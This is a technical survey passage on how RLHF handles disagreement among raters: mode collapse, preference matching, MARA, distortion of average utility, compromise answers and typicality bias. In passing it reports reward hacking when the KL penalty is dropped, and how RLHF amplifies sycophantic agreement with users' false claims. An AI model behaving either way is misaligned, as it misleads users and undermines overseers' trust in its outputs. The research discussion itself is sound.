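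They tested this conditional version on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and used KL divergence to measure how far the policy's relative preference between them was from the reward model's, with zero for a perfect match. The conditional version reduced the divergence from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

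A policy that is certain of one answer scores 2.23 if the reward model would give that answer 11% of the time, and 1.57 if it would give it 21% of the time. The match on Llama therefore remained poor even after the improvement. The OPT result comes from a run with β = 0.1, where the researchers first divided the rewards by β. This sharpened the raters' preferences in the target, turning 60–40 into 98–2. At β = 1, where the target is the fitted preference itself, the OPT score fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

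The method also had side effects. On Llama at β = 1, average answer length rose from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards entropy. The researchers suggest that the threshold made the policy concentrate on answers that were already likely.

The evidence that collapse happens in practice is weaker than the proof that it can happen. Xiao, Su and Long found that the reference model's preference between two sampled answers was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that differences in answer length explain much of the reference model's extreme preferences. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so it shrinks with every token added. If each token has a probability of about one half, an answer 20 tokens longer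 is about a million times less likely, regardless of content.

An opinion can also be worded in many ways. A policy may assign an extremely low probability to one particular paragraph in favour of a higher minimum wage and still argue for a higher minimum wage half the time. For a minority, the important quantity is the total probability of all answers that express its view, and comparing two individual texts doesn't measure it. Preference matching has the same problem, because it gives every text its own share, so a view with more wordings gets more shares.

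A policy that matches its reward model does not always match the raters. On the three answers to the poem, preference matching would produce the frank answer 43% of the time, the tactful one 33% and the encouraging one 25%. Yet 60% of the raters preferred the frank answer, 40% preferred the encouraging one and none preferred the tactful one. The fitted scores preserve the raters' exact split when there are only two answers, but with more answers they reduce the raters' preferences to one compromise ranking.

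### Separating the two parts of the penalty

Slocum and colleagues tested a related method on Mistral-7B, a newer open model. They note that the KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards entropy, and it also rewards answers that the reference policy found likely. Standard training sets both weights to β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own weight α, so that for two answers

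π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)]^(β/α) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

Suppose annotators split 60–40 and the reference policy leans 80–20 towards the majority. Standard training with β = 0.1 gives a policy split of 99.6–0.4, while training with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives 63–37. In the second case, the reference policy still exerts a pull that keeps the text coherent, but it hardly changes the proportions.

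The team trained on Anthropic's comparisons and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a raised sampling temperature, the usual way to make answers more varied, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairings of these measures. It gave a better trade-off on six of the nine when compared with more careful ways of sampling from the DPO model.

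However, the best results came from values of α between β and 1, and quality declined as α approached 1, where the policy is fully proportional. Slocum and colleagues suggest noise in the data as one reason. If some of the raters' disagreement consists of mistakes, giving extra weight to the majority filters them out, much as a majority vote would.

The results in mathematics fit this explanation. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where repeating the most promising method works well. On the hardest problems, with up to 128 attempts at each, the more varied policy found more correct solutions. These experiments show that separating the two weights restores variety without much loss of quality. However, the diversity measures only record how much the answers differ, so they don't show whether each view is as common in the answers as it is among raters.

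### When a concentrated policy is the right solution to the problem

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimal policy under the training objective often lacks variety, even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. People often blame this loss of variety on training that went wrong. The paper's argument compares the probabilities of pairs of answers under the optimal policy.

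Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.5–47.5 split among raters corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.001 makes the preferred answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Anthropic's 2022 experiments used this value of β but ended long before the policy reached the optimum.

If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference policy, whatever the penalty weight β. Such ties are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. They also occur when raters split 50–50 between two answers. If the reference policy favours one of those answers 80–20, the trained policy will too.

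Between these cases, β determines whether the reward or the reference policy has more influence. For the 60–40 split with a reference policy that favours the minority's answer 80–20, the trained policy gives both answers equal probability at β = 0.405 / log 4 = 0.29. It favours the majority's answer only when β is below this value.

The researchers' fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good answers end up equally likely. The developer chooses a threshold for what counts as good. Among the answers above it, the one most likely under the reference policy becomes the anchor, z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

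r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The bonus for answers that are rare under the reference policy exactly cancels the disadvantage of being rare. Answers below the threshold keep their old reward.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward for printing either 1 or 2. Under ordinary training with a range of penalties, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

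A second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, with scores from a reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.88 after a standard method called RLOO. Two versions of MARA reached 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25, so only the second shows a convincing gain over RLOO. Both also scored higher on a reward model that was not used in training. However, a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192 under RLOO and was about as low under MARA, at 0.186 and 0.193.

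In drug discovery, a model trained with MARA found about 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than one trained with the standard method. In two of the four settings, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation across MARA's runs.

MARA gives equal shares to an answer that 60% of raters prefer and one that 40% prefer if both clear the threshold, so it does not represent raters in proportion. If only the first clears it, MARA does not boost the second. The developer's choice of threshold therefore determines which minorities' preferred answers get a boost.

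### How frequent answers get ahead during training

The closed form describes the end of training but not the route. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the route. Expected return is their term for the average reward of the policy's own answers. They consider a policy that gradually adjusts its probabilities to raise this average, with no penalty, and show that the ratio between answers i and j changes according to

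d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. An answer's probability multiplies its own update, so a frequent good answer grows faster than a rare one that is just as good.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 10%, wrong answers make up the other 40%, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 while wrong ones earn 0. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. Their updates are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the more frequent answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. This may help explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on one of two numbers, although the optimum would have kept their starting ratio.

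Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty only opposes it. This goes further than their theorem, which is for the objective without a penalty. With a penalty, the optimal ratio is finite, and it can be moderate if β is large. Once every answer the policy gives earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and any further drift must come from chance in sampling.

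Their correction divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch. Without a penalty, an answer's share then settles in proportion to its reward. They tested it on puzzles with many valid solutions and measured how many the trained model could find.

| Task | Valid solutions found, standard training (GRPO) | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
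| Reconstructing 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Finding Boolean rules for genetic data | 9.5% | 61% |

These are large gains, but the method would need changes before it could represent divided raters. It has to count how often each outcome occurs, which is easy for puzzle solutions but hard for essays, because almost every essay is unique. Someone would first have to sort the essays by viewpoint. The target would also be wrong for rewards fitted to comparisons, because these have no natural zero. Scores of 0.405 and 0 would give shares of 100% and 0%. Adding ten to both scores would fit the raters equally well but change the shares to 51% and 49%. Using the raters' vote shares as the reward would avoid this problem and give a 60–40 split.

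Dropping the KL penalty is an unattractive alternative because a model trained without it can exploit flaws in the reward. *SAGE*, a method for training reasoning models, keeps a modified form of the penalty for this reason.

### When raters' proportions are a sensible target

Proportional answering is a bad fit for factual questions, but hard optimisation helps only when the majority is right. At β = 0.1, if 60% of raters prefer an answer, the policy gives it 98% of the time, whether it is correct or a shared misconception. Xiao, Su and Long call for preference matching only on prompts without a single correct answer.

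The same amplification affects answers that flatter the user's beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the effect depends on the answers the model gives before preference training. If those that agree with the user earn a higher learned reward on average, optimisation increases agreement, including agreement with false claims. Matching would limit the damage from such a bias but still reproduce it. Factual questions need a check against the facts, which neither method provides.

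For matters of taste, the case for matching the split among raters depends on how many answers a person sees. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) considers raters of whom 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A policy that is always direct gives a randomly chosen user the preferred style 60% of the time. A policy that matches the split does so only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, because it often gives each group the other group's style. The majority loses more in total than the minority gains. Learning what each user likes, as the paper proposes, could in principle satisfy everyone.

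Variety is more useful when a user asks for several suggestions, such as names for a character or openings for a story. In four attempts, a 60–40 policy gives a user from the minority at least one answer they prefer 87% of the time, compared with about 7% for a 98–2 policy.

Near-certainty is harder to justify when values are contested. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the fitted rewards reflected these shares, a policy trained with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that favoured no option would choose the higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. For a system that millions of people consult, that is a strong reason to prefer a distribution of answers closer to the survey's.

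Sampling one view at a time, however, makes the model balanced only across conversations. One user in ten would hear that lower taxes on the wealthy are the best solution and might never learn that most people surveyed disagreed. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a single reply that covers several positions. This would inform each user better, but raters could reward it only if it was among the answers they compared. The right proportions are also uncertain. Preference matching would reproduce the raters' own views along with their mistakes, which look the same as sincere disagreement in pooled comparisons.

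Many questions mix facts and values. A debate about taxing the wealthy, for example, involves both whether lower taxes create jobs, which is partly empirical, and how much inequality is acceptable, which isn't. A developer who wanted a model to be accurate on the first question and represent people's views on the second would have to separate them before training, and people who disagree about inequality often disagree about which questions are empirical.

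## How much minorities and the average person lose

Experiments with simulated raters support a common criticism of RLHF, that a single reward serves the largest group of raters at everyone else's expense. But this doesn't always happen. Under some conditions, an answer that almost nobody wants gets a higher reward than one that nearly everyone prefers.

### The case that one reward serves the majority

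Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) expressed the criticism mathematically in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They divide the population into groups. Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons means aiming at the average of these groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, this average is four times as far from the minority's preferences as from the majority's.

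Their theorem turns this distance into a minimum loss for each group:

loss ≥ C · ε · (1 − η) / β²

The loss compares the trained policy with the one that the group's own reward would have produced, judging both by that reward minus the KL penalty. With two groups, ε measures how much their choices differ, from zero if they always choose alike to one if they always choose differently. C is a constant that depends on the reward model's features and on the policy. The guaranteed loss is larger for small groups, for groups with unusual preferences and under hard optimisation. (The outlined proof squares the mismatch between the two rewards, so ε(1 − η) should probably appear squared too. This would make the guaranteed loss smaller.)

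Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF, but much of it would hold for any method that gives everyone the same policy. Groups with different preferences have different ideal policies, so one policy cannot be ideal for all of them. Group size also has a limited effect, since shrinking a group from half the population to almost nothing raises 1 − η only from 0.5 to 1. The theorem gives only a minimum loss, so a lower minimum for the majority does not prove that the majority loses less.

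The proof also assumes that one reward can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, which was impossible for the three answers to the poem.

The experiments are more direct evidence. In the first, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. They generated the comparisons automatically, with 80% favouring the more positive text and 20% the shorter one. After training on a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that did not reflect the preference for brevity. This loss was avoidable. Neither group cared about the other's criterion, so a short, positive review would have pleased both, and the paper's alternative training method produced such reviews.

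The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model. GPT-4 simulated 60 raters from two groups, following different instructions about each group's preferences, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups. They measured how well the reward model predicted each group's choices on new comparisons, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. The table gives the results for one pair of groups.

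| Majority to minority | Choices predicted: majority | Choices predicted: minority | Win rate: majority | Win rate: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

At 2:1, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. The win rates below 50% mean that preference training made the model worse by the minority's standards.

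The majority's win rate barely changed as its dominance grew. Averaged over the three pairs of groups, it was 55.2% at 1:1 and 55.0% at 10:1, while the minority's fell from 52.9% to 45.4%. With only 50 test instructions, each win rate is uncertain by about seven points, but the minority's fell by roughly seven to eight points in all three pairs. A bigger limitation is that GPT-4 supplied both the preferences and the verdicts, and real raters don't all follow one of two written instructions.

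### Evidence from later studies

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared one pooled reward with a method that learns different kinds of preference separately. The pooled reward was 46.9% accurate, with a gap of 15.9 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. Learning the preferences separately raised accuracy to 67.9% and narrowed the gap to 9.6 points. The simulated data contained no labelling mistakes, so pooling alone was enough to cause the failure.

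*PAFO* (2026), a method for personalised reward models, starts by treating a model trained on mixed data as "majority-oriented", then trains copies of it further on each minority's comparisons. The majority among raters may also differ from the majority among users. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, by Li, Fang and colleagues, links unfairness between demographic groups partly to uneven pools of raters, since some people have less access to rating work or do less of it.

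The most detailed evidence from human raters comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (AAAI conference, 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person used five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness, to rate five answers to prompts about gender. Most answers had ratings from several people, and on about 85% of them the raters disagreed.

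The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than conservatives' did, and White participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than Black participants' did. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's.

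Raters within each of these demographic groups were far from sharing the same preferences. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was only 0.33 to 0.44 within each group. A model trained on women's ratings therefore still averages over a great deal of disagreement among women.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

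| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

A majority vote did little better than relying on one person. The amount of data may explain part of the difference between methods, because keeping only unanimous cases discards about 85% of the answers. But averaging also leaves a single rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. When one of three raters finds an answer toxic, the average still distinguishes it from an answer that nobody finds toxic, while a majority vote can treat the two the same.

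Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results support this for toxicity as measured by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The results don't show how much any group gained or lost, because the comparison uses GPT-4o-mini's scores rather than each group's opinion of the resulting models.

People can also lose very little when their preferred answer loses a comparison. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians which answers they found acceptable instead of making them choose one. For each of 107 prompts, three people judged three answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed. Someone who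 prefers one of these answers may still be content with the other.

Chua and colleagues found that 79% of prompts had at least two answers with majority support. They interpret this overlap as a sign of several legitimate cultural perspectives, but leniency could also explain it, since participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each participant had accepted each answer independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural differences than the 79% figure. The study did not train a model.

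### How far average utility can fall

Win rates and prediction accuracy count how many people get what they prefer, but not how much it matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead ask how much average utility a training method can lose. They define distortion as

best achievable average utility / average utility that the trained policy delivers

and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what they could have had. In the poem example, the best answer has an average utility of 6.6 and the frank answer that wins has 6.0, so the ratio for that population is 1.1.

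The researchers assume that people assign each answer a value between 0 and 1 and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same decisiveness k but different values for the answers. This k determines how reliably a rater picks an answer they value at 1 over one they value at 0.

Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is then at least about k for large k, and at most of order k². Their formulas give these ranges:

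| Decisiveness k | Chance of picking the best answer over a worthless one | Distortion of RLHF is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 8.0 | 25.0 |

The guarantee is good for hesitant raters and weak for decisive ones, the same pattern as in the Pell Grant example.

The proof of the upper limit shows where the k² comes from. A rater's chance of preferring one answer to another rises steeply while the difference in value is small, then flattens. Let S = 1/4 be the steepest slope of the logistic function, at zero. Let s = (σ(k) − ½) / k be its average slope between zero and k, the largest possible difference after multiplying by k. With U for average utility, every pair of answers satisfies

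k · [s · U(y) − S · U(z)] ≤ P(y preferred to z) − ½ ≤ k · [S · U(y) − s · U(z)]

The Borda winner is w, and the answer with the highest average utility is y*. Borda counts average ½ across the sample, so w has a count of at least ½. The right-hand inequality then implies that the sample's average utility is at most S/s times U(w).

The winner's Borda count is also at least as high as that of y*. Applying the right-hand inequality to w and the left-hand one to y* gives

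s · U(y*) ≤ S · U(w) + (S − s) · U(sample)

Replacing U(sample) with its upper bound, (S/s) · U(w), gives U(y*) ≤ (S/s)² · U(w). For large k, S/s is close to k/2, so U(y*) is at most about k²/4 times U(w). The factor S/s is squared because the proof uses it twice, first to compare the winner with the sample and then to compare the sample with the best answer.

This bound no longer holds once a KL constraint restricts how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy under the same constraint, so they don't penalize it for failing to reach distant answers. Even so, they prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

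### An answer for 18 people in 100,000

The proof uses three answers and a very small minority. In the version below, k is 10 and the minority is 18 people in 100,000.

| Answer | Value to the 99,982 | Value to the 18 | Average utility | Wins per 100,000 comparisons with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09998 | 21.3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.00018 | 22.5 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.99982 | – |

Answer c is by far the best for nearly everyone, and a and b almost always lose to it. In 100,000 comparisons between a and c, the majority mistakenly chooses a about 12.3 times. The minority considers a and c worthless and picks between them at random, which adds nine wins for a. The majority values b even less than a and mistakenly chooses it over c only 4.5 times, but all 18 members of the minority choose b practically every time. Answer b therefore beats c slightly more often than a does, about 22.5 times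 compared with 21.3.

When raters compare a and b directly, a wins 73% of the time, so a would get the higher Borda count if these direct comparisons were common enough. But if c is more than about 38,500 times as common in the sample as a or b, comparisons with c outweigh the direct ones, and b gets the higher Borda count and, by the Borda theorem, the higher reward.

Now suppose the reference policy gives a and b equally often and practically never gives c. A KL limit of log 2 allows the policy to always give a or always give b, but keeps the probability of c near zero. RLHF picks b, which has a higher reward than a. The average utility of b is 0.00018, while always giving a would yield about 0.1, roughly 550 times as much. In general, a minority of 4/e^k makes the ratio about e^k / (4k), which grows exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues use a larger minority in their proof, 0.045%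 for k = 10, which gives a ratio of about 220.

Pooled training therefore doesn't always favour the majority. In this example, 99,982 people get the answer they like least, while 18 get their favourite. The fitted reward doesn't match anyone's preferences. It ranks c first, b second and a last, whereas the majority ranks them c, a, b, and the minority puts b first and is indifferent between a and c. Gölz and colleagues call the hypothetical person with the reward's preferences a "mythical user".

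A majority can also fail to get its favourite even without a KL limit. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven and blue wins six, so the reward model scores red highest although most people prefer blue. Red is a compromise that everyone ranks first or second, so it is easier to defend than answer b.

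These examples are consistent with the Tulu2-7B experiments. Those experiments had two groups and no third answer that dominated the comparisons, so the larger group had more influence on the fit. *PAFO* describes a pooled reward as majority-oriented, which is reasonable in that kind of setting but not in general.

### When RLHF does respect majorities

Xiao and colleagues offer a reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They proved that if the recorded choices are consistent with a single order of answers, the reward follows that order. This result covers the whole ranking and is similar to their result about the winner when one rater judges each pair.

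Both results apply only to the recorded choices. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" because it follows from developers' unwillingness to pay several people for each comparison. A developer who collected more opinions per pair and fitted the reward in the usual way would lose that agreement.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting restores the agreement but requires many more labels. It would also correct the example with 18 people in 100,000. Answer c would win both of its votes and a would beat b, so the reward would rank them c, a, b, which matches both the majority's ranking and the ranking by average utility. But the data would have to include a vote between a and b, which are extremely rarely compared in the sample that causes the problem.

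The majority's preferences may also not form a consistent order. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that, even with only three raters, a cycle in the majority's preferences becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites the same work for a similar result about growing pools of raters. One answer can still beat all the others when there is a cycle, but no reward can agree with every majority.

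Following the majority can also lower average utility. In the Pell Grant example with k = 1, the information that poorer students need wins 41.5% of comparisons. If a majority vote among enough raters decided each comparison, that information would lose every time, so the reward would reflect even less of how much those students care.

Xiao and colleagues propose a stricter test than majority rule, called group preference matching, and prove that RLHF fails it. They divide raters into groups so that each group's choices fit a Bradley-Terry model, work out the answer shares that match each group, and mix them in proportion to group size. For the poem, this gives 60% frank and 40% encouraging answers, whereas the fitted reward implies that a third should be tactful.

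### How far the worst cases apply

The tiny-minority example depends on conditions that real training data would rarely meet. A developer would need about 12 million comparisons of a with c, and as many of b with c, all for the same prompt, to distinguish win rates of 22.5 and 21.3 in 100,000 with reasonable confidence. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to 33,000 prompts in total. With fewer comparisons, whether a or b came out ahead would depend largely on chance.

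The fitted rewards of the two answers are also close. Even if c makes up nearly the whole sample, b leads a by only about 0.05. But Halpern and colleagues warn that optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the reward. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy would favour b over a by less than two to one. With β = 0.01, the ratio would be more than 200 to one.

Less decisive raters make the example milder but more realistic. With k = 4.6, a rater picks the best possible answer over a worthless one 99% of the time. If the minority is 5% of the population and a is worth 1/4.6, or about 0.22, to everyone else, then b wins 5.9% of its comparisons with c, and a wins 5.0%. Detecting that difference would take about 5,500 comparisons of each with c, and c needs to be only about 45 times as common in the sample as a or b. The reward still ranks b above a, although a has about four times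 b's average utility.

Both versions require an answer that dominates the comparisons but that the reference policy almost never gives. In the 0.018% version, c is so valuable that giving it just 0.02% of the time would more than double the policy's average utility. This mismatch is unlikely when the comparisons consist of the reference policy's own answers, but more plausible when a developer trains a small model on comparisons between larger models' answers.

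When the comparisons do come from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues know that the distortion can still reach about k, but they leave its upper limit open. They also show that if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed k. They say this could matter for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

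A large ratio can also overstate the loss, because the ratio depends on which answers count as worthless. In the example with a ratio of 550, the average person loses 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every answer were worth one point more to everyone, the loss would be the same but the ratio would be 1.1. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so they can't show which of these ratios is right.

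Measurements on human ratings suggest much smaller ratios. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to test Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF with better worst-case guarantees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person, then used held-out ratings to measure how much each group valued the result. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so that group got roughly 78% of the utility that the best single policy for it would have delivered. A method that could give different groups different answers reduced this distortion to 1.08.

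This is indirect evidence about RLHF. The choice of coffee also matters about equally little to everyone, so the ratio would probably be larger for questions like the one about the Pell Grant, where a few people need the answer far more than reading it bothers everyone else.

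## Why answers drift toward what nobody minds

People who call a language model's answers bland may mean one of three things. The model may settle on compromises that few people love and few object to, it may give nearly the same answer every time, or it may hedge or refuse instead of committing to an answer. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, a model that compares time to a river in four answers out of five is repeating itself, but it isn't compromising between people's views.

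Disagreement among raters directly explains why a policy gives compromise answers. It only partly explains why the answers are repetitive, because tastes that raters share also narrow the policy's answers. The link between disagreement and hedging is an inference from the mechanism that produces compromises.

### How a compromise wins with little support

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common rater types judge summaries of a text. Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers a medium length.

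| Summary | Value to type A | Value to type B | Value to type C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but gets the highest fitted reward. Suppose raters with decisiveness k = 1 compare a medium summary with a short one. Types A and C each prefer the medium summary by one point and choose it 73.1% of the time. Type B prefers the short summary by three points and chooses the medium one 4.7% of the time. The medium summary therefore wins 50.3% of these comparisons, and by symmetry it wins the same share against the long one.

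The medium summary wins because the logistic function flattens as differences in utility grow. A one-point difference moves a rater's probability of choosing a summary 23.1 percentage points from 50%, while a three-point difference moves it only 45.3. Two mild preferences for the medium summary therefore add up to 46.2 percentage points and narrowly outweigh one strong preference against it, even though they total only two points of utility against three.

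A lead of 50.3 to 49.7 makes the medium summary's reward only 0.013 higher than the others'. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives a medium summary if the reference policy gives all three lengths equally often.

| Raters | Comparisons won by the medium summary | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose with k = 1 | 50.3% | 34% | 36% | 64% |
| Always pick the answer they value more | 66.7% | 50% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

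With k = 1, the tilt towards the medium summary hardly matters unless optimisation is very strong. The tilt is much larger when raters are fully decisive, because two of the three types then choose the medium summary every time. When raters are hesitant enough that k falls below about 0.96, the tilt reverses and the medium summary loses to both of the others.

Shirali and colleagues call this effect "mediocrity promotion", a fair name if the aim is to maximize average utility. But when raters are decisive, a majority prefers the medium summary to either alternative. It is also the best choice for the worst-off group, since always writing long summaries would give types B and C no utility. The larger loss comes from giving everyone the same length. Always writing medium summaries yields an average utility of 1.00 and always writing long ones yields 1.33, but giving each type its favourite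 would yield 3.00.

The median voter theorem helps show when a compromise will win. If the answers lie along a line and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other answer by majority vote. In the summary example, the middle person is of type C and wants a medium length, so that length wins. For the ten people with poems, the answers run from frank to encouraging, but the middle of the group likes frank criticism best, so the tactful compromise loses. Pooled rewards follow Borda counts rather than majority votes, but the two agree in both examples. Disagreement favours a compromise when people's favourites are spread out on both sides of it, and much less when a majority prefers one end.

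A simulation by Shirali and colleagues produced the same pattern with more answers. They placed 40 possible answers around a circle and simulated three equally common types of rater, whose favourite answers were spaced ten steps apart. Average utility was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO favoured answers near the middle one.

They also relabelled Anthropic's comparisons as if raters cared only about length. Each label came from one of three rater types, chosen at random, who preferred long, short or mid-length text. A standard reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as average utility, so pooling the types caused limited error in this test. DPO did so for only 67.4% of pairs. Both methods would produce the same ranking if trained perfectly, so most of the difference between them must come from imperfect training rather than from how they combine preferences.

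### Compromise in real opinions

The survey question about electric vehicles suggests that real opinions can produce the same result. The respondents were Republicans and people who lean Republican (45%), Democrats and people who lean Democratic (48%), and everyone else (7%). The Borda winner, "not too likely", was only the second or third preference of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility and was the first preference of the Republican group and the second of the smallest group.

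This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The respondents described their own plans, not the answer they would like a model to give. Shirali and colleagues also chose this question to illustrate a discrepancy that most of their survey questions don't show.

Trained models don't always end up in the middle of public opinion either. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that the opinions of fine-tuned language models skewed to the left. A policy that compromised between all Americans would not have leaned that way. The models could still have reflected a compromise among their raters, if those raters leaned left, or the lean could have come from earlier training. Many users can strongly object to an answer that none of the raters minds.

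### Repetition and the taste for familiar text

Raters who agree completely can still make a policy repetitive. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people systematically prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychology research that found people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process.

To measure the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers used a language model without preference training to estimate how likely each text was, and then modelled the reward as

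r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. An α of zero would mean that raters don't care how typical the text is. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one language model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another (GLM 4.5), so raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to more typical text.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

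π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the policy's probabilities are proportional to the reference policy's probabilities raised to a power γ greater than one. Probability therefore shifts from rarer answers to more common ones. With γ = 2, for example, a 60–40 split between two equally good answers becomes 69–31.

The researchers estimated α = 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.0057, which gives γ of only 1.06 when β = 0.1. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would overstate the measured effect, giving γ = 6.7 and turning the same split into 94–6.

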